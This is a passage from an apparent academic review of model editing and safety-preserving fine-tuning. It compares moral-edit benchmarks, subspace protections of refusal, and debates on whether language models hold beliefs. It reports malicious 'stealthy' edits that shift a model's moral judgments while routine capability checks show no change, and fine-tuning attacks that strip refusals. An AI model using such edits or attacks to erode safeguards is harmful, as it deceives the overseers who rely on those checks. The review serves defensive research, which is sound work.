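The same problem affects the evidence on locality. Each edit came with ten neighbouring prompts about different actions, to which the original judgment should still apply. The usual locality measure is whether the model's answers to these prompts stay the same, but its scores were identical in every comparison, so it could not distinguish the methods. Ripa and Davies instead measured the average change in the judgment's probability, where lower is better.

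The new scores were excellent for every method, but a word's probability can't fall much if it starts near zero. The frameworks in which GPT-2 XL barely preferred the original judgment also had the smallest changes. ROME's average was 0.0 for care ethics and virtue ethics, 0.0003 for deontology and 0.0013 for utilitarianism. The scores may be low partly because there was no judgment to damage. Ripa and Davies call their locality prompts and method limited.

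### Wider moral shifts in BehaviorBench

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that the effects of edits were much less contained. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, draws 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to hard dilemmas. Some edits change what the model would do in a scenario, and others change its judgment of an act. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either exaggerate their own part or give teammates credit. A benevolent edit steers the model towards giving credit, and a malicious edit steers it towards exaggerating.

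The researchers edited open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used both ROME and a form of fine-tuning, as well as in-context editing, which only adds an instruction to the prompt. ROME and fine-tuning were highly effective on the edited scenario in both directions.

Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and measured moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model gave the answer labelled as morally right, across whole datasets. One edit could shift accuracy on scenarios that were not part of the edit. The shifts appeared at every level of difficulty, and edits to behaviour and edits to judgments had similar effects. ROME and fine-tuning shifted accuracy more than in-context editing did. The paper reports the sizes of the shifts only in bar charts, including one in the appendix with error bars from five repetitions, so the existence and direction of the effect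 are clearer than its typical size.

Questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, followed by commonsense morality and then deontology. This is only a little like an entrenchment ranking, because it compares whole datasets, which differ in format and difficulty as well as subject, and does not show which of two conflicting judgments a model would give up.

Huang and colleagues define behaviour editing as a change that produces the target behaviour while keeping f\*(x) = f(x) for every input x outside the edit, where f is the original model and f\* the edited one. A single edit that shifts moral accuracy across a dataset does not meet this formal goal.

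Ordinary checks for side effects would have missed the violation. The edited Llama3-8B was tested on two sets of factual questions, as well as on maths and textual inference, and none of its average scores moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. After malicious edits with ROME, for example, accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 62.2% to 61.8%. Huang and colleagues, in the AAAI conference proceedings of March 2026, call such edits stealthy for this reason. An edit can thus be local with respect to trivia and arithmetic but not morality.

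### Why both results can hold

CounterMoral found almost no change on neighbouring prompts, while BehaviorBench found changes across many scenarios. The studies differ in their models, probes and metrics, and the difference in metrics alone could explain the different results.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "dishonesty" after a neighbouring prompt from 0.0014 to 0.0010. CounterMoral records a change of 0.0004, which is ROME's average. Now suppose an edit has the same relative effect on a model choosing between two actions, dividing the odds of the right choice by 1.4. A model that preferred the right action by 55% to 45% would now prefer the wrong one by about 53% to 47%, which lowers its moral accuracy. CounterMoral's metric therefore barely registers changes in improbable words, even when changes of the same relative size would reverse close decisions.

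The probes also differ. CounterMoral checks whether particular words, such as "dishonesty", still fit other actions. Many of BehaviorBench's questions require a verdict or a choice between two options, so many scenarios share the same few answers. An edit that makes one of those answers generally more likely could affect hundreds of scenarios. The datasets are mostly balanced between labels, so a model that always gave the same label would score about 50%. A general bias towards one label could therefore explain a fall towards 50%, but not a fall far below it.

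Finally, GPT-2 XL is a small model that only continues text, and it had weak preferences about much of CounterMoral. BehaviorBench mostly used larger models that developers had trained to follow instructions, and these began with enough moral accuracy for an edit to reduce it. Finding out which factor matters most would require running both sets of probes on the same edited model.

### How editing benchmarks overstate success

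Recent work suggests that reported scores for model editing are too high even on plain facts. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 19,249 ordinary questions and edited models to correct their wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with success rates of about 96% in the literature.

Most of the gap came from the scoring. Earlier tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer while testing the rest, so an early mistake can't affect what follows. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors. When Yang and colleagues let models write freely and stop by themselves, average reliability on CounterFact fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, with the same dataset and kinds of edit. After 1,000 sequential edits, success under realistic conditions was only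 about 10%. CounterMoral used the default settings of the same software library, EasyEdit, so its perfect reliability scores may also be somewhat inflated.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models take account of a sentence's meaning. They edited a model to say that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Edited models often answered "English" again. On a version of CounterFact, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the target word 95.6% of the time after the positive prompt and 73.1% of the time after the negated one. When they inserted the negated sentence instead, the model still gave the target word after the positive prompt 83.0% of the time.

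Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the target word. Their results vary more than their claim of a collapse on every dataset suggests. On another dataset, AlphaEdit's figures were 65.4% after the positive prompt and only 4.2% after the negated one.

Their second test asked models to label the edited statement true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit produced the new answer 86.0% of the time on a version of CounterFact, but the model labeled the statement correctly only 31.2% of the time. This gap bears on belief depth, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. A similar edit to a moral judgment might lead a model to complete "cheating demonstrates" with "creativity" and still label that sentence false. The model might also complete "cheating does not demonstrate" with "creativity". Neither CounterMoral nor BehaviorBench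 includes this kind of negation test.

Locality weakens as edits accumulate. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that most methods preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits, and that after 10,000 edits some models gave empty replies or random characters. AlphaEdit does considerably better, but Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that its protection also has limits. They reproduced its main scores after 2,000 edits, with 99.3% reliability and 69.0% locality on Llama3-8B. After 5,000 edits, reliability had fallen to 49.0%, about the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers. After 10,000 edits, it had recovered to 69.4% on Llama3-8B and to 97.8% on GPT-J, and it is still unclear why.

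How well the method works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, reliability was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP in a way that breaks the assumptions behind the update.

They also measured refusal, using a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B began with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the others. None of the edits was about refusal. AlphaEdit's guarantee did not prevent the loss because it covers the values of 100,000 sampled facts, not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

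## The view that protected representations carry entrenchment

AlphaEdit's list of facts did not protect the general ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who wants to preserve this ability in a model could protect the internal activations that many answers depend on, instead of the answers. If a network represents the cruelty of an act in much the same way whatever the wording, protecting that representation might protect the judgment in all its wordings.

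A protected representation is a direction or subspace of a network's activations or weights that developers prevent later training from changing. Most methods for doing this are designed to preserve refusal, and researchers present them as safety measures without making any claim about belief revision.

### How to estimate a direction

While a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. To find a concept in these vectors, researchers usually start from two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the standard formula, known as the difference of means:

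v = (mean of h(x) over the harmful prompts) − (mean of h(x) over the harmless prompts), rescaled to length 1

Here h(x) is the activation vector that prompt x produces at a chosen layer and token. Averaging cancels whatever varies within each set. Suppose two descriptions of a cruel act produce the activations (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and two harmless acts produce (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The second coordinate, which differs only with the wording, averages to zero in each set. The means are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 0), so v = (1, 0).

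The dot product v·h measures how strongly a new prompt activates the direction. Researchers check that the direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by this method, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Chua and colleagues estimated theirs from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

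The formula also keeps every accidental difference between the two sets. If all the prompts in one set contained the word "morally" and none in the other did, v would partly detect that word.

### Keeping weight updates out of a safety subspace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a method for preserving a model's refusals while a developer fine-tunes it with LoRA. Before fine-tuning, the method runs harmful prompts through the model and collects the activations that enter each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix X. Two steps then use C = XXᵀ, which measures how large these activations are along each direction.

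The first step determines which part of W may change. Multiplying W by C magnifies W's effect on these activations. Zhang and colleagues break the product into components ordered by size and freeze the large ones. They then undo the multiplication by C in the 128 smallest and use the results as the starting values of LoRA's two small trainable matrices, B and A.

The second step builds a projection P from the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. Since PX = 0, the fine-tuned layer satisfies

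(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

where W′ is the frozen part. Whatever values B and A take during training, the layer's output on the sampled prompts stays the same. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, so the argument repeats up the network.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on film reviews, news topics and school maths, with unsafe examples mixed into the training data (10% of it for maths). They measured attack success with a classifier that flags unsafe replies to malicious prompts that were not in the training data. AsFT, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, penalises updates that stray from the direction in which safety training moved the weights.

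| Method | Attack success after reviews | Review accuracy | Attack success after news | News accuracy | Attack success after maths | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 28.9% | 2.4% | 64.7% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA alone | 48.0% | 94.5% | 17.6% | 84.3% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 6.0% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 1.2% | 95.6% | 2.4% | 85.6% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

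Almost all of the protection comes from the projection. Attack success after maths training was 52.0% without the projection and 5.2% without the special starting values. When the unsafe share of the maths data rose to 20%, attack success was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 60.0% with LoRA alone.

The protection depends on how many harmful prompts are used to compute the projection. Attack success after maths training was 24.8% with 120 prompts but fell to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220, and further prompts helped little. A few hundred prompts therefore seem to cover most of the directions that other explicit harmful requests use.

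### Holding activations in place as well

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a constraint on weights alone is not enough. A layer with weights W and input h computes y = f(Wh), where f acts on each entry separately. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, then for small changes

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The first term in the brackets is the effect of new inputs on the old weights, and the second is the effect of new weights on the old inputs. If a method removes only one of these terms, the other can still change the output.

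The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to projections such as GuardSpace's. On a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if fine-tuning has altered some earlier weights. If exact projections cover every trainable matrix, both terms are zero on the sampled prompts. The argument still applies to prompts outside the sample and to any weights without a projection.

Peng and colleagues' own method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), uses both kinds of protection. For the weights, it builds a projection from harmful prompts much as GuardSpace does, but for the output matrix of a layer's MLP, and it treats all eigenvalues below a small threshold as zero. For the activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. Peng and colleagues trained the autoencoder on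 about 100 million tokens. Harmful prompts that the model had refused made up 70% of them, and general web text the rest. They recorded the safety-related features z on harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and then added a penalty for moving them:

L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖z_now − z_before‖² over a batch of harmful prompts)

Learning without Forgetting compares the old and new models only on the customer's data, whereas CWAC compares them on harmful prompts that the developer supplies. A large enough gain on the task outweighs CWAC's penalty, as it does EWC's.

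The next table gives attack success averaged over the same three kinds of task.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best earlier method | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.45% | 18.88% | 10.81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.03% | 17.64% | 9.77% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.45% | 33.70% | 24.22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.23% | 19.69% | 10.05% |

Average task accuracy was within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on all four models. Each constraint alone beat most of the earlier methods, and using both together worked better than using either alone.

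The protection weakens when the data contain more harmful examples or the learning rate is higher. On Llama-2-7B, attack success rose from 10.50% with 5% harmful examples in the review data to 30.78% with 50%, though ordinary fine-tuning reached 82.02%. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increased attack success against CWAC from about 35% to 68%. A projection that covered every relevant prompt and weight would protect the model at any learning rate, so much of the damage must come through directions or weights that CWAC leaves unprotected. Peng and colleagues tested mainly explicit harmful requests and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they list both as limitations.

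Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so the comparisons within each paper are more informative. For example, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat answers 23.8% of the questions correctly in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 70.81% in Peng and colleagues'.

### Choosing better coordinates

A third approach rotates the weights, then freezes individual numbers in the result, as one might freeze EWC's most important parameters. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, start from the observation that refusal depends on combinations of many weights, so even if some are frozen, changes to the others can still disrupt it.

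For example, suppose a layer has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and harmful requests produce the activation (0.6, 0.8), so the layer's output on them is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Freezing w₁ does not fix this output, because w₂ can still change it. If we instead describe the layer by the coefficients a = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ and b = 0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂, then freezing a fixes the output, and training can still change b.

Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, finds such coordinates from activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals. It decomposes HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of H are the activations, and replaces each weight matrix W with WU. It then scores every coefficient by how sensitive the loss on safe refusals is to it, freezes the top 10% and trains the rest. The rotation partly compensates for EWC's diagonal approximation, which omits interactions between parameters.

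In a preliminary test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 53.84% with nothing frozen. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered it to 33.95%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.43%. Freezing 10% after the rotation lowered it to 14.67%.

The rotation helped less in the main experiment, which used Llama-2-7B-Chat and maths data. Attack success was 20.78% after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.17% with the most important original weights frozen, and 6.90% with WSR-Tune. Maths accuracy was 41.17%, 40.41% and 38.99% respectively. Freezing just 1% of the rotated coefficients gave an attack success of 6.82%, which suggests that refusal is concentrated in a few of them. But Kim and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method separately, so gentler training may explain part of the difference from ordinary fine-tuning.

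### Why a shared direction resembles a belief

The best argument for the analogy is that many wordings of a judgment can share one direction. EWC could protect one wording much more than another, and AlphaEdit protected only the keys on its list. Estimating a direction from hundreds of prompts averages out most of the differences in wording, so the direction is closer to the content that the prompts share. GuardSpace's results support this for refusal, since its projection came from one collection of prompts and reduced unsafe replies to prompts from other collections.

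The protection still weakens as a wording departs from the sample. Suppose a layer scores acts with the weights (0.6, 0.8), a positive score means "wrong", and the sampled prompts all produce the activation (1, 0). The projection then freezes the first weight and leaves the second free to change. An unsampled wording with activation (1, 0.2) scores 0.76, and the second weight has to fall by 3.8 to flip the judgment. Another wording, with activation (1, 0.8), scores 1.24, but its judgment flips after a fall of only 1.55. The second judgment is easier to flip despite its larger margin because more of the wording's activation lies outside the protected subspace.

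### A verdict that flips while the protected direction stays fixed

Another problem arises when the protected direction is not the one that determines the verdict. Suppose fine-tuning is not allowed to change the activation along the direction (1, 0). Later layers compute the verdict by taking the dot product of the activation with (0.6, 0.8), and a positive result means the verdict is "wrong".

Before fine-tuning, a description of someone burning a cat for fun produces the activation (1, 0.2). The readout is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the network judges the act wrong. After fine-tuning, the activation is (1, −0.8). Its component along the protected direction is still 1, as the protection requires, but the readout is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.04, so the network no longer judges the act wrong.

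The verdict's protection depends on the angle between the two vectors. Let c be their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With a protected component of 1, the verdict flips when the free component falls below −c/√(1 − c²). This threshold is −0.75 in the example, where c = 0.6. At c = 0.95 it is about −3.04, so the activation has to move much further. If the two vectors point the same way, no change in the free component can flip the verdict.

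Even then, training could change the readout. If the activation stays at (1, 0.2) and the readout becomes (−0.2, 0.8), the result is again −0.04. These two routes correspond to the two terms in Peng and colleagues' formula. To protect a judgment, a developer has to find the direction the verdict depends on and keep the later layers using it in the same way.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

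Something like this gap exists in real models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction that encodes whether a request is harmful and another that encodes whether the model will refuse it. The harmfulness direction appears at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction appears at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request.

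Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, such as whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

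Zhao and colleagues posted a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal, so a direction that produces that answer may not represent refusing. They accepted that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may elicit the words of a refusal more than a decision to decline. If so, a method that preserves the refusal direction preserves something even further from a moral judgment than a decision to decline.

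Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. The training examples rewarded only compliance, which a model could learn without learning that the requests were harmless. The harmfulness judgment may therefore have survived because nothing contradicted it, and its survival when refusal gave way need not reflect a difference in entrenchment. A network that registers a request as harmful and then carries it out also doesn't meet the definition of a moral judgment used here, which requires the verdict to hold across uses.

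Chua and colleagues respond to the separation by trying to close it. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closest around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests activate both, with the loss

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. Further terms apply the same idea while the model is writing its reply and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. Across four kinds of attack, HARC divided average attack success by 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

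HARC strengthens refusal against hostile prompts, but Chua and colleagues do not claim that it withstands later fine-tuning. As the weights change during their training, the directions they extracted at the start gradually stop matching the model's activations, so they periodically re-estimate the directions and blend the new estimates with the old. A method that protects a direction fixed before fine-tuning may likewise end up protecting something the model no longer uses.

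### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question the assumption behind most of these defences. They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for any linear subspace that carries only safety.

They first took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training and found its strongest directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on maths and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. These directions made both updates more effective than randomly chosen directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should matter only for the harmful update. With half of the directions kept in Llama-2-7B, maths accuracy was 26%, against 25% for random directions, and harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.61, against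 2.15.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning. However, their figures for Llama-2-7B show a larger gap between the strongest directions and random ones on harmfulness than on maths, where the two differed little. The strongest directions accounted for about half of the full rise in harmfulness, and random ones for about a quarter.

The second experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy, and there was no sign that the removal selectively affected the harmful part of the update. The third experiment measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap. Alignment updates and harmful updates affect safety in opposite ways, so they should overlap heavily if a safety subspace exists. The largest overlap was between the maths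 and harmful updates. In the fourth experiment, the activation subspaces of two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for maths problems.

The activation result is compatible with a refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations of the form (x, 1) and harmless ones (x, −1), where x varies widely. Both sets span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet the second coordinate separates them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that certain directions strongly influence refusal in a given model, but they deny that this establishes a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training.

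Their prediction about defences has held up less well. They expected projections to reduce harmfulness only by reducing usefulness to a similar degree, but GuardSpace reduced attack success after maths training from 56.0% to 3.6% and slightly improved accuracy. One likely reason is that GuardSpace applies its projection throughout training, so the model can learn the task along the directions that remain. Ponkshe and colleagues projected each update after training had finished, so the model could not recover what the projection removed. GuardSpace also takes its subspace from the activations of harmful prompts rather than from earlier weight updates.

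Kim and colleagues suggest that rotating to better coordinates allows more targeted protection, even though safety and other abilities are entangled in the original coordinates. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' measurements, because a rotation turns all subspaces together and doesn't change their overlaps. The rotation makes it easier to choose a small set of numbers to freeze, but it doesn't give safety its own subspace. A protected subspace can therefore preserve refusal and still contain much else, which makes it hard to read as the rank of one particular judgment.

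### Moral concepts in activations

All of these defences protect refusal. Other researchers have located moral concepts in activations, mostly using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for the first five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the difference of means on about 200 scenarios per foundation, with breaches of mere convention as a control. Steering the models along a direction shifted their answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

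The directions were already present in models trained only to predict text, and later training changed them in different ways. A standardised measure of how well a direction separates moral content from breaches of convention rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by between 0.09 and 0.34 for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary post-training therefore changes moral representations, and a developer who wants them to stay the same would need some way to protect them.

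It is less clear that these directions are the right thing to protect. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights define a direction, for each of the six foundations. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about its foundation from matched neutral sentences. The direction for care, for example, may therefore indicate that a sentence concerns care without indicating whether the act it describes is right or wrong. A network could keep that direction intact and still reverse its judgment of cruelty.

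The six directions are distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If a verdict depended on a vector with cosine similarity 0.26 to the protected direction, the threshold in the worked example would rise from −0.75 to about −0.27. Protecting the care direction would then do little to protect a verdict that depends mainly on fairness.

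Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for each kind of dilemma lay partly in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the direction as representing the tension between the two concerns before any resolution, so it gives no ranking of them. Adding noise to the activations gave no ranking either, since no foundation was reliably harder to disrupt than the others.

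Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that produce verdicts. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, and others differ in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Five annotators checked the pairs, and 227 remained. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and in each of 14 models they identified the ten heads that most influenced moral answers.

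These heads contribute to every kind of judgment about conduct. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Many features that had looked moral responded mainly to that word. The models represent which standard is being applied, but this information has little effect on the verdict. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction that encodes this information, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models they tested.

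Given these results, protecting the direction specific to morality would cover only a small part of what produces a moral verdict. Protecting the shared heads would cover more, but would also make it harder to change the model's judgments about manners and prudence.

None of these studies used a moral direction to protect a judgment through further training, and neither did *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which compares steering with persona instructions in the prompt. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing tools. They could contrast acts that a model judges wrong with acts it judges acceptable, protect both the resulting direction and the layers that turn it into a verdict, and fine-tune the model on something else. They would then ask for the verdicts again in wordings they had not sampled, and check whether the model could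 still learn new rules for table manners.

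## The view that there is no belief set to entrench

EWC, locality constraints and protected representations all preserve something in a network. Comparing them with entrenchment assumes that some of what they preserve is a belief or a judgment. A sceptic can reject that assumption. If a language model has no settled beliefs, there is nothing in it to rank by entrenchment, however strongly some of its outputs resist change.

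Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for doubt in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Four of the twelve open problems they list concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all. They object that researchers adopted the goals of belief revision without first showing that models have beliefs to revise. They do not conclude that models lack beliefs, and they want better editing methods, including ones for changing a model's moral values.

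### Whose belief an edit would change

Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree with one another. On one account that Hase and colleagues discuss, a model therefore simulates agents, inferring from the prompt what kind of author is writing and continuing as that author would. Beliefs then belong to the simulated authors. A model might condemn burning cats when it continues a sermon and approve of it when it continues a fictional torturer's diary. An edit that makes burning a cat acceptable comes with no context, so it is unclear which author's belief it changes. This could be one reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another.

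Other researchers compare language models to databases. A database has no aim to store only true or consistent entries, so if two entries conflict, the people who built it are at fault. If models are like this, we should not expect them to restore consistency after an edit, and developers have to do it instead.

Hase and colleagues argue against both comparisons by pointing to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and further training favours the kinds they rate highly. RLHF rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, which gives the model an aim beyond imitating authors or storing text. Nobody knows how large the effect is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adds that models can use new names to refer to new things, which is hard to explain if they only pass on what their sources wrote.

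Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model playing a character takes on the character's beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an ether carries light. A linear probe, trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, scored each claim on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the character's identity 98.4% of the time, but raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained those claims 14.2% of the time. A more thorough form of character training increased the rise in probe scores to 0.12 and the rate at which the model maintained the claims to 62.3%.

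A single view of the facts thus seems to persist under shallow role-play, which counts against the pure simulator account. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track something close to belief but distinct from it, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Training can also change the view. Training that made the model broadly malicious moved false statements about historical atrocities, including praise for those responsible, by 0.28.

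### Why a few training steps may not be revision

Even if a model does have one set of beliefs, Hase and colleagues doubt that a few steps of training on a single answer would engage any ability to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and RLHF uses a fixed set of human ratings. Neither requires the model to take in new information about a changing world, so neither obviously teaches it how. But they note that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative, which suggests that some capacity for revision may exist.

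Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describing fine-tuning and editing as external modifications to a model rather than the model's responses to evidence. On this view, norms for changing beliefs over time, such as Bayesian updating, do not yet apply to language models. Resistance to an edit would then be more like resistance to surgery than reluctance to be persuaded. The theory of entrenchment, however, is about an agent that has to choose which beliefs to give up.

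It is also unclear which measure of a model's degree of belief, or credence, an edit should change. A model can express 80% confidence that an act is wrong by giving the answer "wrong" a probability of 80%, or by giving the answer "wrong, I am 80% sure" a probability of 100%. An edit that raises the probability of "wrong" to 95% may not change the model's stated confidence. Hase and colleagues see no way to choose between the two measures, because researchers do not know which one reflects a given model's credences.

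### Background beliefs and the scope of an edit

The objection that bears most directly on entrenchment is that the right consequences of an edit depend on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are, so two agents can see the same apple and rationally end up with different beliefs. To judge whether a model has responded rationally to an edit, one would need to know its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken these beliefs into account.

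The same problem arises for moral judgments. Suppose a developer edits a network so that it no longer accepts B, the judgment that burning a cat for fun is wrong. It must also give up the rule against cruelty to animals, because that rule entails B. Logic does not determine whether it should also give up D, the judgment that burning a dog for fun is wrong. An agent that condemns burning dogs only because it condemns all cruelty to animals should give up D, while an agent with a separate attachment to dogs should keep it. These two agents may have accepted the same judgments before the edit and differed only in their priorities, like Abe and Bob in the steel subsidy example.

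Under the contraction rule, the priorities determine whether D survives the removal of B. D survives if and only if B < B∨D, which means that the agent holds "at least one of these two acts is wrong" more firmly than it holds B.

A locality test has to list in advance the answers that an edit should leave alone. Whether D belongs on the list depends on how B∨D ranks, so the tester needs an entrenchment ordering to write the test, even for judgments that seem irrelevant to the edit. The promise rule P survives only if B < B∨P, and an agent that found all the worlds outside its belief set equally plausible would lose P along with B. Testers list the promise rule without hesitation because almost everyone has an ordering on which giving up a judgment about cats doesn't require giving up one about promises.

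Locality therefore presupposes an ordering, so it can't supply one. If testers write the list from their own moral views, the score measures how well the edited network agrees with those views. If they want the list to reflect the network's own priorities, they first have to find out what those are.

### An edited model and an ideal Bayesian agent

Hase and colleagues responded to these problems by building a small world in which the right consequences of an edit are known exactly. They wrote a text of 204 million tokens, in a simple formal language, about people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata. Some properties of these entities depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 83 million parameters on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the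 100,000 facts.

They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It counts how often each statement occurs, starting with one imaginary observation of every possibility. In an invented example with only two schools, suppose nine statements in the text put a woman at school A and none put her at school B. The probability that she studied at B is 1/11. If an edit counts as 1,000 new observations of B, that probability rises to 1,001/1,011, or about 0.99. If 70% of B's graduates are politicians and 5% of A's are, the probability that she is a politician should rise from about 0.11 to 0.69.

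The researchers prepared 5,000 such edits and applied them to the transformer by fine-tuning it with LoRA. The table shows how often the transformer's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| Statement tested | Matching answers before | Matching answers after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited statement, all edits | 96% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
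| A dependent fact, all edits | 93% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The same property of another subject, all edits | 92% | 91% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| A dependent fact whose answer should change | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |

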